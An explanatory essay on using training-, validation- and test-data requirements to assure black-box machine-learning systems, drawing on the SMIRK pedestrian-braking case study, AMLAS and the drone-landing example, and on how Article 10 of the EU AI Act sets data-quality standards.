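# Data-quality requirements as a proxy for assuring black-box machine-learning systems

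## What does it mean to assure a system through its data?

In machine learning, developers collect examples instead of writing rules, and an algorithm adjusts a general-purpose mathematical model until its outputs match the examples well enough. This method often works where hand-written rules have failed, but the result is difficult to approve because no document states what the finished model will do with a given input, and its inner workings are millions of numbers that mean little to a reader. Regulators and safety engineers have often responded by setting data-quality requirements, which are conditions that the set of examples must meet, such as covering night as well as day or carrying correct labels. People then check the data as a proxy for how the system will behave.

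### One detector and its data

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents SMIRK, an emergency braking system for country roads that a research team built in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object in the car's path, a learned model classifies the object from a camera image, and the car brakes if the model classifies it as a pedestrian. The model can miss a pedestrian, or it can mistake a traffic cone for one and make the car brake hard unnecessarily. That may also be fatal, because the driver has no chance to counteract the braking.

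Training data are the examples used to set a model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million parameters. A training algorithm runs the model on an image, compares the box the model draws around a pedestrian with the box in the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The team made ten passes through the training data.

Validation data are examples that developers hold back from training and use to tune the model and choose between versions. The SMIRK team set aside about a fifth of its development images for this. It kept frames from the same video sequence on the same side of the split, so that the validation set would not contain near-copies of training images. The detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the system treats the object as real only if the score is high enough. The team used 27,843 validation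 images to set this threshold at 0.448, which held false alarms to about one per thousand images.

Test data are examples that developers hold back until the end and use to measure the finished model. One target for SMIRK was that the detector should miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

Lawyers and engineers sometimes use these names differently. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines the three sets much as above, but allows the validation set to be part of the training set. Safety engineers often follow *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a method from the University of York that SMIRK's team also adopted. In AMLAS, "development data" covers both training and validation data, "internal test data" is for the developers' own tests, and "verification data" is for a separate check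 once the developers think the model is fit for release. Developers may run the internal tests many times and use the results to pick the best candidate, so by the definitions used here, the internal test data serve partly as validation data. Only the verification data are test data in the strict sense. AMLAS also uses "data validation" to mean checking that the datasets meet their requirements, not using validation data.

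### Black boxes and justified confidence

A black-box system is one whose outputs people can observe but whose internal workings do not tell them reliably what it will do. Secrecy is beside the point. Anyone can download SMIRK's code and its trained model, and still nobody can read off from the parameters whether the detector will pick out a child half hidden by a hedge. (Testers also use "black-box" more narrowly, for any test that relies on inputs and outputs alone.)

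Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Engineers usually set out this justification in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. When the claim is about safety, they call the argument a safety case.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives the claim a formal shape. Let A stand for the assumptions about the operating domain, the range of conditions in which people mean to use the system. Let G stand for the guarantee that each output must satisfy, for instance that the detector places a pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. Ideally one would show that, for every input i, if A(i) holds then G(i, M(i)) holds, where M(i) is the system's output. No one can prove that for a camera on an open road. The practical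 claim is weaker:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

where AC is a level of reliability that the developers or a regulator fixed beforehand. Even this is awkward to establish. The probability depends on how often each situation turns up on real roads, and, as Burton points out, nobody can characterise that distribution perfectly for a system of this complexity. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation, and assurance is always an inference from incomplete evidence.

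An assessor can look for that evidence in the data, in the development process, in the model's internals or in its behaviour under test. For SMIRK, the data are the images and their labels. The process records include the results of two formal inspections in which automotive specialists reviewed the requirements and the data specification. To study the internals, an engineer might draw heat maps of the image regions that contributed to an output, although Burton warns that such methods do not necessarily measure anything that leads to failures. Behaviour under test includes how the detector handles images and how the whole braking system responds in simulated encounters. Burton counts requirements on training data among the steps that developers take at design time, and measurements of the model and the system are needed to confirm that those steps worked. Burton does not expect any single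 category of evidence to be enough for a convincing argument.

### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

Safety engineers commonly sort data requirements under four headings. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson define these in *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, and both AMLAS and SMIRK use them.

Relevance is how well the dataset fits the operating domain. SMIRK's specification requires every image to show a road from the viewpoint of a camera on the car. Adding footage from surveillance cameras on tall poles would break this requirement, because pedestrians look different from above than they do from the car.

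Completeness concerns how the samples are spread across the operating domain, including combinations of conditions. A dataset might contain many night scenes and many running pedestrians but nobody running at night. The number of combinations grows quickly. For a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign, Hawkins and colleagues count seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 cases. They accept that most practical systems will never have complete data in this sense, and ask developers to find the gaps and explain why each is tolerable.

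Accuracy is how closely the samples and their labels match the truth. SMIRK's labels must enclose the whole pedestrian in a box no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. If the boxes regularly cut off people's legs, the detector will learn to misjudge where a pedestrian is standing.

Balance is the distribution of samples within the dataset. A dataset with fifty thousand images of adults and two hundred of children is unbalanced, even if it has equal numbers of images with and without a pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, whose training data came overwhelmingly from male patients (93.6%). Ashmore and colleagues distinguish balance, which one can judge from the dataset alone, from completeness, which requires comparing the dataset with the world outside it. Two hundred images of children may be enough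 to cover every pose and distance, but the dataset is still unbalanced because adults far outnumber children.

These qualities can conflict. The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2021), from the Japanese national research institute AIST, gives the example of snow in Tokyo, which falls on one or two days a year. A self-driving car has to handle snow, so its training data needs a much larger share of snowy images than that. A shop's sales forecast trained with the same emphasis on snow might do worse on all the other days. So whether a dataset is good depends on what the model is for. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) has a longer list of characteristics, with separate groups for machine learning and for sensor data.

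### Causes of behaviour and measurements of behaviour

Requirements on training data and test data can have identical wording but serve different purposes. In Burton's causal account, a limitation in the training data leaves the model with a weakness. Some input on the road then exposes the weakness, and the model produces an error. If nothing downstream catches the error, the car acts unsafely. Test data play no part in this chain. If the team deleted every test image after training, the detector would be unchanged, but the team would have lost its means of finding out how good it was.

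Suppose that night-time images are missing. If only the training data lack them, the detector will probably do badly at night and the test will show it. If only the test data lack them, the detector may work well at night, but there is no evidence that it does. If both lack them, the detector may well miss people in the dark and still get an excellent test score. This last case can easily happen because developers often split a single collection of images into training and test sets.

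The same difference applies to labels. A wrong label in the training data changes the model, whereas a wrong label in the test data changes only the model's measured performance. Hawkins and colleagues report a study of retinal scans in which the errors of "the same ML model" fell by 30% in relative terms when three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. This description suggests that the fall came from changing the labels used to measure the errors, not from changing the model.

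In SMIRK, whether the data meet a requirement can depend on which set is checked. The simulator offered eight human figures, but the detector was trained on only three, all adults: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in a business suit. The child and the construction worker appear only in the verification data. This makes the test demanding, since the detector has to recognise figures unlike those it was trained on. But the team also required the dataset to represent ages fairly, and the training data contain no children, although the full dataset does.

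The two purposes can also call for different data. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who gather verification data to look for realistic ways to make the model fail, such as fog, rain and ice together with an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road, a combination rare in ordinary driving. They also insist on hiding the verification data from the developers, who could otherwise find a model that handles those particular images without fixing the general fault. Once test results feed back into development, the test data influence the behaviour they are supposed to measure. AIST also allows that training and testing may need data with different characteristics. Legal texts tend to treat the sets together. Article 10 of the AI Act, for example, covers training, validation and testing data.

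### Four conditions for a workable proxy

AIST's guideline relies on proxies because it assumes that developers cannot satisfactorily quantify qualities such as safety. It has them assess things they can examine during development instead, including datasets. It treats data quality as a means to the quality of the system, or a cause of its deterioration, and never as the final goal. This leaves open how well data quality indicates the quality of the system.

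A similar question has come up over computing power. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, ask whether regulators can use the amount of computation that went into training a model as a sign of the risk it poses. They credit computation with six useful features. One is that it tracks what the developer can afford to spend on compliance, which has no bearing on assurance, and another is that regulators can know it early, which is welcome but not essential. The remaining four carry over to data, with some adaptation:

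1. Meeting the requirement makes acceptable behaviour much more likely.
2. People can measure whether a dataset meets the requirement.
3. An outsider can check the measurement.
4. A developer cannot meet the requirement cheaply while the system's behaviour stays bad.

The first condition is more exacting than it looks. By Bayes' rule, learning that a system's data meet the requirement multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by the ratio

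P(data meet the requirement, given an acceptable system) / P(data meet the requirement, given an unacceptable system)

In an invented example, half of all detectors are acceptable, and 95% of the acceptable ones have data that pass the requirements. If 60% of the unacceptable ones also have data that pass, a pass raises the chance that a detector is acceptable from 50% to only 61%. If only 5% of them do, it rises to 95%. "Garbage in, garbage out", the premise on which the Japan AI Safety Institute builds its guidebook, concerns only how often acceptable detectors have good data. If poor data reliably spoil a detector, nearly every acceptable detector has good data, but many unacceptable ones may have good data too, and the proxy is strong only if few do. Hawkins and colleagues hold that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will satisfy its safety requirements, and ask only that the data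 be sufficient to make such a model possible. Some requirements on behaviour may have no counterpart in the data. SMIRK's team traced its twelve requirements for the detector to the data and found two with no connection, one of them the speed at which the detector must process images.

Some requirements are much easier to measure than others. A script can check the size of a labelled box, but it is harder to say whether a collection includes "sufficient" examples of something, and SMIRK's team removed that word from the requirements it had borrowed from an earlier project. Outsiders can easily check SMIRK's data because its 185 gigabytes of annotated images are available from a Swedish host. Heim and Koessler note that the company supplying the computers can confirm how much computation a developer used without seeing the model or the data. But counting the children in a private dataset requires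 access to it, or trust in someone who has had access.

The fourth condition matters because developers respond to requirements. When images of children are not required, a dataset with many of them may well indicate a careful developer. Once there is a quota, a careless developer can meet it with copies of a single photograph, each rotated by a degree. Rotating images is a legitimate way to make a model more robust, so the copies would not look out of place. The denominator of the ratio above then rises, and a pass becomes weaker evidence.

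How strictly to apply the conditions depends on what the result will be used to decide. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder proxies should have lighter and less final consequences, so they would use computation only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. A weak data requirement could similarly be used to send a detector back for more tests. Approving the detector for road use based on its data would require a far better proxy.

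## Why treat training data as the specification?

Engineers who write ordinary safety software first decide what the system must do, then refine each requirement until a programmer can turn it into code without interpreting it. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019), a paper from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes two levels of requirement. High-level requirements set out what the design has to achieve, and low-level requirements set out how to achieve it, often in pseudo-code or formulae. For example, an aircraft that must detect its own landing usually has an undercarriage switch that closes when the wheels take the weight. A low-level requirement might then be "set the status to landed once the switch has been closed for half a second". An assessor can check this requirement against the high-level one, and then check the code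 against this requirement.

Developers of a learned model do not write such a sentence. Banks and Ashmore propose using the training data instead, as an abstract form of the low-level requirements. Sensor recordings labelled "landed" replace the half-second rule. They also do not think that developers could close the gap by writing more carefully. If someone can specify the exact behaviour in advance, they argue, machine learning is arguably the wrong technique for a safety-related system.

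The lack of a specification matters because established safety arguments depend on one. Banks and Ashmore consider five principles that other researchers drew from software safety standards. Developers should identify the safety requirements, preserve their intent while breaking them down, show that the software satisfies them, control any hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces, and gain confidence in the software in proportion to its contribution to the risk. They judge that machine-learning developers using current practice can adequately identify the requirements and match their confidence to the risk, but struggle with the other three principles. A conventional program that monitors the model and overrides it could help, although it might also cancel the benefit of using machine learning.

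They ask only whether the low-level requirements, now in the form of data, preserve the intent of the high-level ones, not whether the finished software meets those requirements. In an ordinary project these are separate tasks, because code can fail to follow even a flawless specification.

### From an aviation standard to nine areas of confidence

DO-178C, a key safety document for aircraft software, contains seven criteria for low-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore translate these into nine areas in which developers need confidence in their training data. The "target computer" is the one that will run the software in service.

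| Low-level requirements should be | So the training data should |
|---|---|
| compliant with the high-level requirements | be sufficient; cover both normal operation and abnormal conditions |
| accurate and consistent | be correct in format and meaning; be self-consistent |
| compatible with the target computer | be compatible with the target computer |
| verifiable | be verifiable |
| in line with standards | conform to standards |
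| traceable | relate to the intent of the high-level requirements |
| algorithmically correct | relate to the intent of the high-level requirements; be free of bias; be correct in format and meaning |

Every demand in the left column has at least one counterpart in the right column. Banks and Ashmore take this as a sign that the nine areas are necessary, but say it does not show that they are sufficient. They list some matters the nine areas leave out, including where the data came from, who controls it, how much processing it needed and whether an investigator could audit it afterwards.

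The table does not even show that all nine areas are necessary. Any one of five areas could be removed, and each of the seven demands would still have a counterpart. Without "be free of bias", for example, algorithmic correctness still has two. The reason to keep these five areas has to come from the particular faults they guard against, which Banks and Ashmore illustrate with an invented example.

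### A drone that must know when it has landed

The example is a medium-sized drone that lands on unprepared ground, where a switch on the wheels would not be feasible. A neural network has to use four measurements (vertical acceleration, horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed) to decide whether the drone is "in air", "on approach", "landing" or "landed". This is the entire high-level requirement, and the training data have to supply the rest of the specification.

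The developers record a suitable light aircraft as it lands on various surfaces in various conditions. Landings are expensive, and nobody is likely to make many of them with a deliberately broken sensor, so the developers use a program to generate a larger, synthetic dataset from the recordings. This already makes the data harder to link to the high-level requirement. A recorded landing plainly relates to the task of recognising landings, but showing that a synthetic one does too requires detailed knowledge of both the drone and the generating program.

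Bias can easily enter here by accident. The drone may encounter many kinds of weather and ground that the test aircraft did not, and a generator trained on a narrow range of landings may produce data that is even narrower. The developers may also find hardly any examples of some conditions. Banks and Ashmore allow that developers may be unable to fill such gaps, in which case the operator might have to keep the drone out of those conditions until someone has collected more data. A data requirement can therefore affect the rules for using a system as well as the system itself.

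Simple tools can check some aspects of correctness, such as whether every altitude is a number in a plausible range. It is harder to check that the synthetic values are distributed as real ones would be, or that nobody has tampered with a small fraction of the examples. For abnormal conditions, the developers have to decide which faults the drone should survive. Banks and Ashmore think it reasonable to expect one of the four inputs to fail, but not three at once, so the data should include landings in which the altimeter reads 100 feet while the other inputs indicate a touchdown.

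Self-consistency is the most revealing of the nine areas. Suppose the drone lands very smoothly in wet conditions. The accelerometers register almost nothing, and stray reflections make the altimeter read high. The recording looks like flight, but its correct label is "landing". If the data also contain ordinary flight with nearly the same readings, no model can get both right from these four inputs, however much data the developers collect. They may have to add another sensor. Developers can find this fault in the drone's design by examining the data before they train a model, which is perhaps the best argument for looking at the data early.

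Banks and Ashmore regard the remaining three areas (standards, compatibility and verifiability) as much the same as in ordinary software. Their one important exception is that direct verification may not be possible, because training data convey general behaviour instead of exact rules.

### How AMLAS argues from the data

Hawkins and colleagues build AMLAS on the same idea, that data encode the requirements the model will embody. The data stage is the third of six. In the first two, developers define the model's role in the larger system and its safety requirements. In the last three, they train, verify and install the model. They return to earlier stages whenever they find a problem in a later one.

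AMLAS requires developers to write down safety requirements even when they have training data. Hawkins and colleagues accept that people often treat requirements as implicit in the data, and that this vagueness is part of the appeal of machine learning. But accidents are rare, and developers still have to show that the system controls the risk of accidents, which takes concrete requirements. Someone therefore has to turn a requirement such as "identify pedestrians near the crossing" into a statement about the position and size of boxes in an image. The data requirements follow from such statements.

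In the data stage, the developers of a model that reads chest X-rays in British hospitals might require every image to be representative of the three types of machine used there, so that the model does not learn from peculiarities of images made elsewhere. They then write a justification report, in which they argue that their data requirements are sufficient to make an acceptable model possible. They typically draw on expert review and statistical analysis.

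Next, the developers gather and process the data, and extend them if necessary. If the model has to tolerate images rotated by up to 15 degrees, they may add copies of each image rotated in one-degree steps. Other medical datasets may have missing values, which the developers could fill in, for instance by estimating a patient's blood pressure from age. Hawkins and colleagues put the proportion of missing values in clinical records at 30% to 80%. The developers log such decisions because many datasets could meet the same requirements.

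In data validation, developers have to justify any discrepancies between the datasets and the requirements. If some images come from American hospitals but the system will be used in another country, they have to explain how patients, policies and equipment differ between the two countries and why the differences are tolerable. Sometimes they also have to justify missing data. For example, footage of a small child running in front of a fast car would be highly relevant to a pedestrian detector, but nobody can reasonably collect it.

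All this supports the claim that the data are sufficient, which Hawkins and colleagues divide into the claims that the requirements on the data are sufficient and that the data satisfy them. The claim that the model is safe enough rests separately on verification. For every safety requirement, people sufficiently independent of the development must verify the model with at least one test or mathematical proof. The argument about data supplements this main argument by giving a reason for confidence in how the developers made the model. A developer who completed only the data stage, however well, would have no direct evidence that the model met any safety requirement.

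### SMIRK's data and SMIRK's results

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies all six stages to one product, so readers can compare the data that passed the checks with the resulting detector. The team chose an easy operating domain of single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with a 70 km/h speed limit, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Scripts sent each of the simulator's eight human figures through 616 scenarios, in which the figure crossed the road at various speeds, angles and distances or moved along it. Another hundred scenarios used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, for which the car should not brake.

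The team then validated the data. Automated checks covered image dimensions, box placement and the spread of distances. To check balance, the team compared the mix of pedestrians with Swedish accident records. Children and young people make up 23% of the population but 12% of the pedestrians who die in collisions, and the child figure appears in 12.5% of SMIRK's pedestrian scenarios. The team broadly followed the pattern of deaths but raised the share of women from 31% to 37.5% for fairness.

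The table separates claims supported by the data from claims supported by later tests. The detector's results are for the detector alone, measured on the verification data.

| Claim | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The images cover the required pedestrians, speeds, angles and distances | Data: scripts, inspections, plots | Accepted by the team |
| The labels fit the pedestrians | Data: labels from the simulator, manual check of a sample | Accepted by the team |
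| The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m | Test of the detector | 0.18% |
| It makes at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 m | Test of the detector | 2.1 per 1,000 |
| It places pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position | Test of the detector | Largest error 12.8 cm |
| It processes at least ten images a second | Test of the whole system | Slowest image took 0.05 seconds |
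| The car brakes for a pedestrian in its path | Test of the whole system | Braked in 25 of 25 scenarios, collided in 2 |
| The car does not brake for other objects | Test of the whole system | No braking in 13 of 13 scenarios |

The detector failed to meet one of its targets even though the team had accepted the data. It made 330 false detections in 158,066 images, about twice the permitted rate. The count overstates the danger, because roughly half of the false detections were badly fitting boxes around distant children, for whom braking would have been correct. But on the internal test data the rate was 4.2 per thousand, and nearly all of those errors were cones and spheres that the detector mistook for people.

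The cause seems to be a gap in the data that the requirements did not rule out. They required the dataset to contain both positive and negative examples. About 2% of the images in the development data had no pedestrian, and about one image in 430 showed a cylinder, the only one of the five shapes in that set, so the team had met the requirement as written. The validation images the team used to set the confidence threshold contained the same cylinder. Using a simulator made the problem worse, because simulated scenes contain only what someone puts there, whereas footage of real roads is full of bins, signposts and animals. The team concluded that how to specify negative examples for simulated data remains an open question.

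The team had planned for unfamiliar objects by adding a second network, an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images. An autoencoder usually reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error is too large, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake for it. With the autoencoder, false detections fell to 0.15 per thousand images, well within the target, and the system rejected all the plain shapes.

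The autoencoder also rejected some people. The share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the 7% limit. Over all distances, the team counted 2,762 additional misses caused by the autoencoder in the verification data, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. This may be because he was absent from the training data, but the team found the problem only through testing.

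Even perfect data would not have prevented the two collisions. In one, a woman started 20 metres from a car travelling at 16 metres per second (about 58 km/h) and ran towards it. SMIRK detected her in the first possible image and braked immediately, but the car had no room to stop and hit her at almost full speed.

### How closed are the internals?

The argument for relying on data has three premises: that people cannot learn enough from a model's internals, that the data determine its behaviour, and that data are easier to inspect than models. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the same defence laboratory, describe the problem with internals as one of traceability. An engineer can trace a requirement to training examples and test cases, but typically not to the part of the model that implements it. The engineer can therefore show that the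 model handles particular examples, but not that it meets the requirement in every case.

Some models are less opaque. Hawkins and colleagues point out that decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, can let doctors see the basis for a prediction when the data have few dimensions. The drone has only four inputs, so its developers might consider a small tree before settling for a black box. Researchers can also prove useful properties of some neural networks. For example, they have proved that a network for avoiding collisions between drones does not give inconsistent alerts in certain regions of its input space.

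Such proofs are much less helpful for networks that process camera images. It may be possible to prove that a network will give the same answer for one image if no pixel changes by more than 0.06, but Hawkins and colleagues remark that the user learns little from this about how the network will cope with rain. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that such proofs gave limited additional confidence. SMIRK's team relied on testing because it considered formal methods too immature for a network as complex as its 191-layer detector.

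Research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, has since advanced. By 2026 researchers could separate the activity inside a large language model into many thousands of recurring patterns, match many of these to concepts that people recognise, and trace some of the steps behind a particular answer. These accounts leave some of the activity unexplained and cover only inputs that someone has chosen to study, whereas an assurance case needs a claim about the whole operating domain. Interpretability research might reveal a fault that nobody had thought to test for, but it cannot yet substitute for the missing low-level requirements for a large model.

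So the premise holds for the systems that cause the most concern, although not for every learned model. However, it does not favor examining the data over testing the model, because an assessor who cannot read a model has just as much reason to test it.

### How far do data determine behaviour?

SMIRK provides good evidence that data matter a great deal. Its team took the detector's design unchanged from a public software package and trained it without pretrained parameters, so it learned about pedestrians only from the team's images. In experiments on the validation data, a small change to those images, adding cylinders, proved essential for the detector to tell people from plain shapes. The autoencoder was unreliable within ten metres, which the team attributed to a shortage of close-up images.

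Data are also the natural place to make repairs. A programmer can look for the faulty line when a conventional program fails a test, but Hawkins and colleagues note that when a learned model fails, it is hard to see how to change the model itself. In their example, the developers find that a detector makes more mistakes in bright sunlight, so they collect more sunlit images.

As Banks and Ashmore themselves say, the data determine behaviour only in combination with the learning algorithm and the structure of the network. Hawkins and colleagues describe five models trained for the same task. All five exceed the minimum accuracy for each of ten classes of object, but each is the most accurate on a different class, so someone has to choose between them. The best choice may differ between town and country. Data requirements cannot settle the choice, because all five models have the same development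 data.

SMIRK's team had to make such choices too. The software package ranks candidate models by a score that gives 90% of its weight to an average over ten standards, from loose to strict, for how closely the detector's boxes match the true ones. The team replaced it with a simpler score based only on the loosest standard, because this made the safety argument easier to follow. It then chose the confidence threshold, which trades missed pedestrians against false detections. If the team had set the threshold at 0.9 instead of 0.448, the car would have behaved differently with the same training data.

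The data are a main cause of the system's behaviour, and in SMIRK probably the main one, but "determine" is too strong because developers can still build better or worse systems from the same data.

### Are data easier to inspect than models?

A road-safety expert who knows nothing about neural networks can understand a photograph and its label, but not 7.5 million parameters. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that developers group examples by the hazard they relate to, so that an assessor can find, for example, all the difficult cases for one cause of accidents. Data also exist before the model does, so people can find a contradiction like the drone's wet landing before training begins.

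Inspecting a whole dataset is harder. SMIRK's verification data alone contain more than 200,000 images, and people could look at only a sample of them. The team could trust the labels because they had each pedestrian's exact position from the simulator, which nobody has for real footage. Some properties may be easier to find in the model than in the data. Banks and Ashmore say that bias is difficult to detect in data, and refer instead to methods that look for it in the trained algorithm.

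A deeper difficulty is that we can understand an example without knowing what a model will learn from it. An image of a cylinder on a road is easy to interpret, but nobody could have told from it whether the detector would learn to ignore upright objects in general or only cylinders. The tests with cones and pyramids showed which it had learned. Inspecting the data works well for finding problems with the examples, such as bad labels or missing conditions, but poorly for predicting how a model will extend them to new cases.

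### From main cause to sufficient cause

Even if all three premises were secure, they would not establish that good data are enough. Let D be a training dataset, let c stand for everything else that goes into training, including the network's design, the developers' settings and chance, and let M(D, c) be the resulting model. Three different claims are easy to confuse:

- **Data are a main cause.** If developers change D and keep c the same, the behaviour of M(D, c) often changes in ways that matter.
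- **Good data make success possible.** If D meets the requirements, there is some c for which M(D, c) behaves acceptably.
- **Good data suffice.** If D meets the requirements, M(D, c) behaves acceptably for nearly every c that competent developers might choose.

The cylinder example from SMIRK supports the claim that data are a main cause of a system's behaviour. AMLAS requires developers to justify the claim that good data make success possible. An assessor who wants to rely on the data in place of the behaviour needs the claim that good data suffice, which follows from neither of the others. SMIRK is a small counterexample to that claim, because competent developers met their data requirements and the detector still made too many false detections until they added another component.

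If training data take the place of low-level requirements, then checking the data amounts to reviewing the specification, which does not replace testing the model. Aircraft engineers would not skip testing a program because its specification had passed review. They would have even less reason to skip testing a learned model, because a programmer at least tries to follow each line of a specification, whereas a training algorithm only reduces the average error over the examples.

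SMIRK's data requirements may have been too weak. The team could now require the training images to include many kinds of harmless object and a construction worker. Each addition would exclude some datasets that lead to bad detectors, and enough additions might make it plausible that good data suffice for a narrow task. Engineering standards often improve this way. But the team learned about the cones and the construction worker from tests. A new kind of system would have no history of failures to learn from, so there would be little reason to think its list of data requirements was complete.

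Bloomfield and colleagues give data a more modest role that does not depend on this. In their template for a sensor with a learned component, data adequacy is one of four parts of the evidence from development, along with the choice of algorithm, the training process and the software tools. Together these give the assessor a prior belief about how well the sensor works. Real and simulated trials then confirm or revise that belief. A justified prior is valuable because failures rare enough to be tolerable may never appear in a trial of practical length. Bloomfield and colleagues call combining the two kinds of evidence "extremely important and technically challenging". To decide how strong the prior should be, an assessor would need to know how often systems with good data misbehave, and a single braking system in a simulator is not enough to estimate that rate.

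## What do laws require of the data?

Legislators have had to set data requirements without knowing how often systems with good data misbehave. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains some of the most detailed rules. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of products that already need approval, such as medical devices, and systems used for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

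Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, so the Act's data rules would apply to a braking system like SMIRK only indirectly, if the European Commission wrote similar requirements into vehicle legislation.

### Article 10, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of *Article 10* requires a provider that trains a model to develop the system on training, validation and testing data that meet certain quality criteria. For systems that involve no training, such as a set of hand-written rules for ranking benefit claims, paragraph 6 applies the criteria only to the test data. This division makes sense because no data shaped the rules, but a poor test set would still give a false picture of how well they work.

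Suppose that a provider trains a system to rank job applicants on ten years of a bank's hiring records. Paragraph 2 requires "data governance and management practices" that suit this purpose and deal in particular with:

- design choices
- how the provider collected the data, where they came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected them
- labelling, cleaning and other preparation
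- assumptions about what the data measure
- whether enough suitable data are available
- biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination
- measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases
- gaps in the data that prevent compliance with the Act, and ways to address them.

The item on assumptions covers a fault that accuracy checks can miss. The bank's records show whom recruiters hired, and the provider assumes that these decisions measure suitability. If the recruiters regularly passed over good candidates, the model will learn to pass over similar people even if every label matches the records. However, paragraph 2 mostly regulates the provider's conduct. It requires the provider to assess whether it has enough data but doesn't specify how much is enough.

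Paragraph 3 sets a standard for the data themselves. They must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for that purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the provider means the system to be used. These requirements are close to the engineers' relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, but they include no numbers. The plain-language summary that the Commission prints above the article leaves out "to the best extent possible", so someone who reads only the summary will think the law demands error-free data.

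The paragraph ends by allowing providers to meet these standards through individual datasets or a combination of them. The most natural use of this provision is to pool several sources of training data. But the text could also be read more loosely, as letting test data make up for a gap in the training data. SMIRK's dataset might pass under that reading, because its verification data included a child even though its training data did not.

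Under paragraph 4, datasets must take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. A provider that sells the bank's ranking system to a hospital in another country would have to ask whether data on bankers' careers help predict nurses' careers. Under Article 42 of the Act, a system is presumed to comply with paragraph 4 if the provider trained and tested it on data that reflect its setting. The presumption covers only compliance with that paragraph, so a provider cannot use it to show that the system works.

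Paragraph 5 allowed providers to use sensitive personal data to look for bias. The EU replaced it with a broader provision in 2026.

### How "free of errors" became "to the best extent possible"

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out the first version of these rules. Inside Privacy's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary, describes a requirement to train high-risk systems on datasets broad and representative enough to cover all relevant scenarios. The Commission gave three reasons for regulating training data: safety, bias and discrimination, and privacy. The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* endorsed these reasons.

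The Commission's formal proposal followed in April 2021. Over the next three years the wording changed as member states and the European Parliament took their positions.

| Year | Text | Standard for the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | White Paper | Broad and representative enough to cover all relevant scenarios |
| 2021 | Commission's proposal | Relevant, representative, free of errors and complete |
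| 2022 | Member states' position | Relevant and representative; free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" |
| 2023 | Parliament's position | Relevant, "sufficiently representative" and "appropriately vetted for errors" |
| 2024 | Adopted Act | Relevant and "sufficiently representative"; free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" |

The final text took "sufficiently" from Parliament and "to the best extent possible" from the member states, which said they had changed several requirements, including those on data quality, to make them more feasible and less burdensome. It dropped Parliament's phrase about vetting, under which compliance would have depended on the provider's checks, whatever errors remained. Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act* warned that such vetting could still be technically demanding.

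Almost no large dataset could meet a literal duty to have no errors. On a natural reading, the softer wording makes a dataset with 5% wrong labels lawful if nobody could reasonably have done better, and unlawful if the provider could easily have corrected them. The resulting model might be equally bad in either case. A finding of compliance is therefore evidence that the provider took care, and only indirectly evidence of how many errors the model learned from.

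Before the Act, EU law had no general quality standard for training data. *A Legal Framework for AI Training Data* (Hacker, 2021) argued that existing law dealt inadequately with the risks of poor quality and discrimination. Data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate, but people often dispute whether it applies to a training set, for example one with the names removed. The paper proposed quality rules that would apply whether or not data-protection law did. Article 10 also applies whether or not the data is personal, so it covers photographs of empty roads as well as medical records.

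*Recital 67*, part of the Act's official statement of reasons, says that high-quality data are vital to the performance of many AI systems, so that a high-risk system "performs as intended and safely" and does not become a source of unlawful discrimination. It also says that a system may perpetuate and amplify biases in historical data. Engineers make the same causal claim, that data shape a system's behaviour, when they treat training data as a specification, though the recital does not claim that good data are enough on their own.

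### What the Act requires beside data

*Article 9*, as the European Commission publishes it, suggests that its drafters did not think good data were enough. It requires providers to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. They must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. They should remove risks through design where possible and otherwise control them, and they must give users the information they need. Article 9 thus covers risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements, including those on data.

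Providers must also test the system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. This requirement is close to Burton's formula, and SMIRK's limit on missed pedestrians is such a threshold. The Act sets no figure, so the provider of the hiring system has to decide how often the system may reject a suitable applicant.

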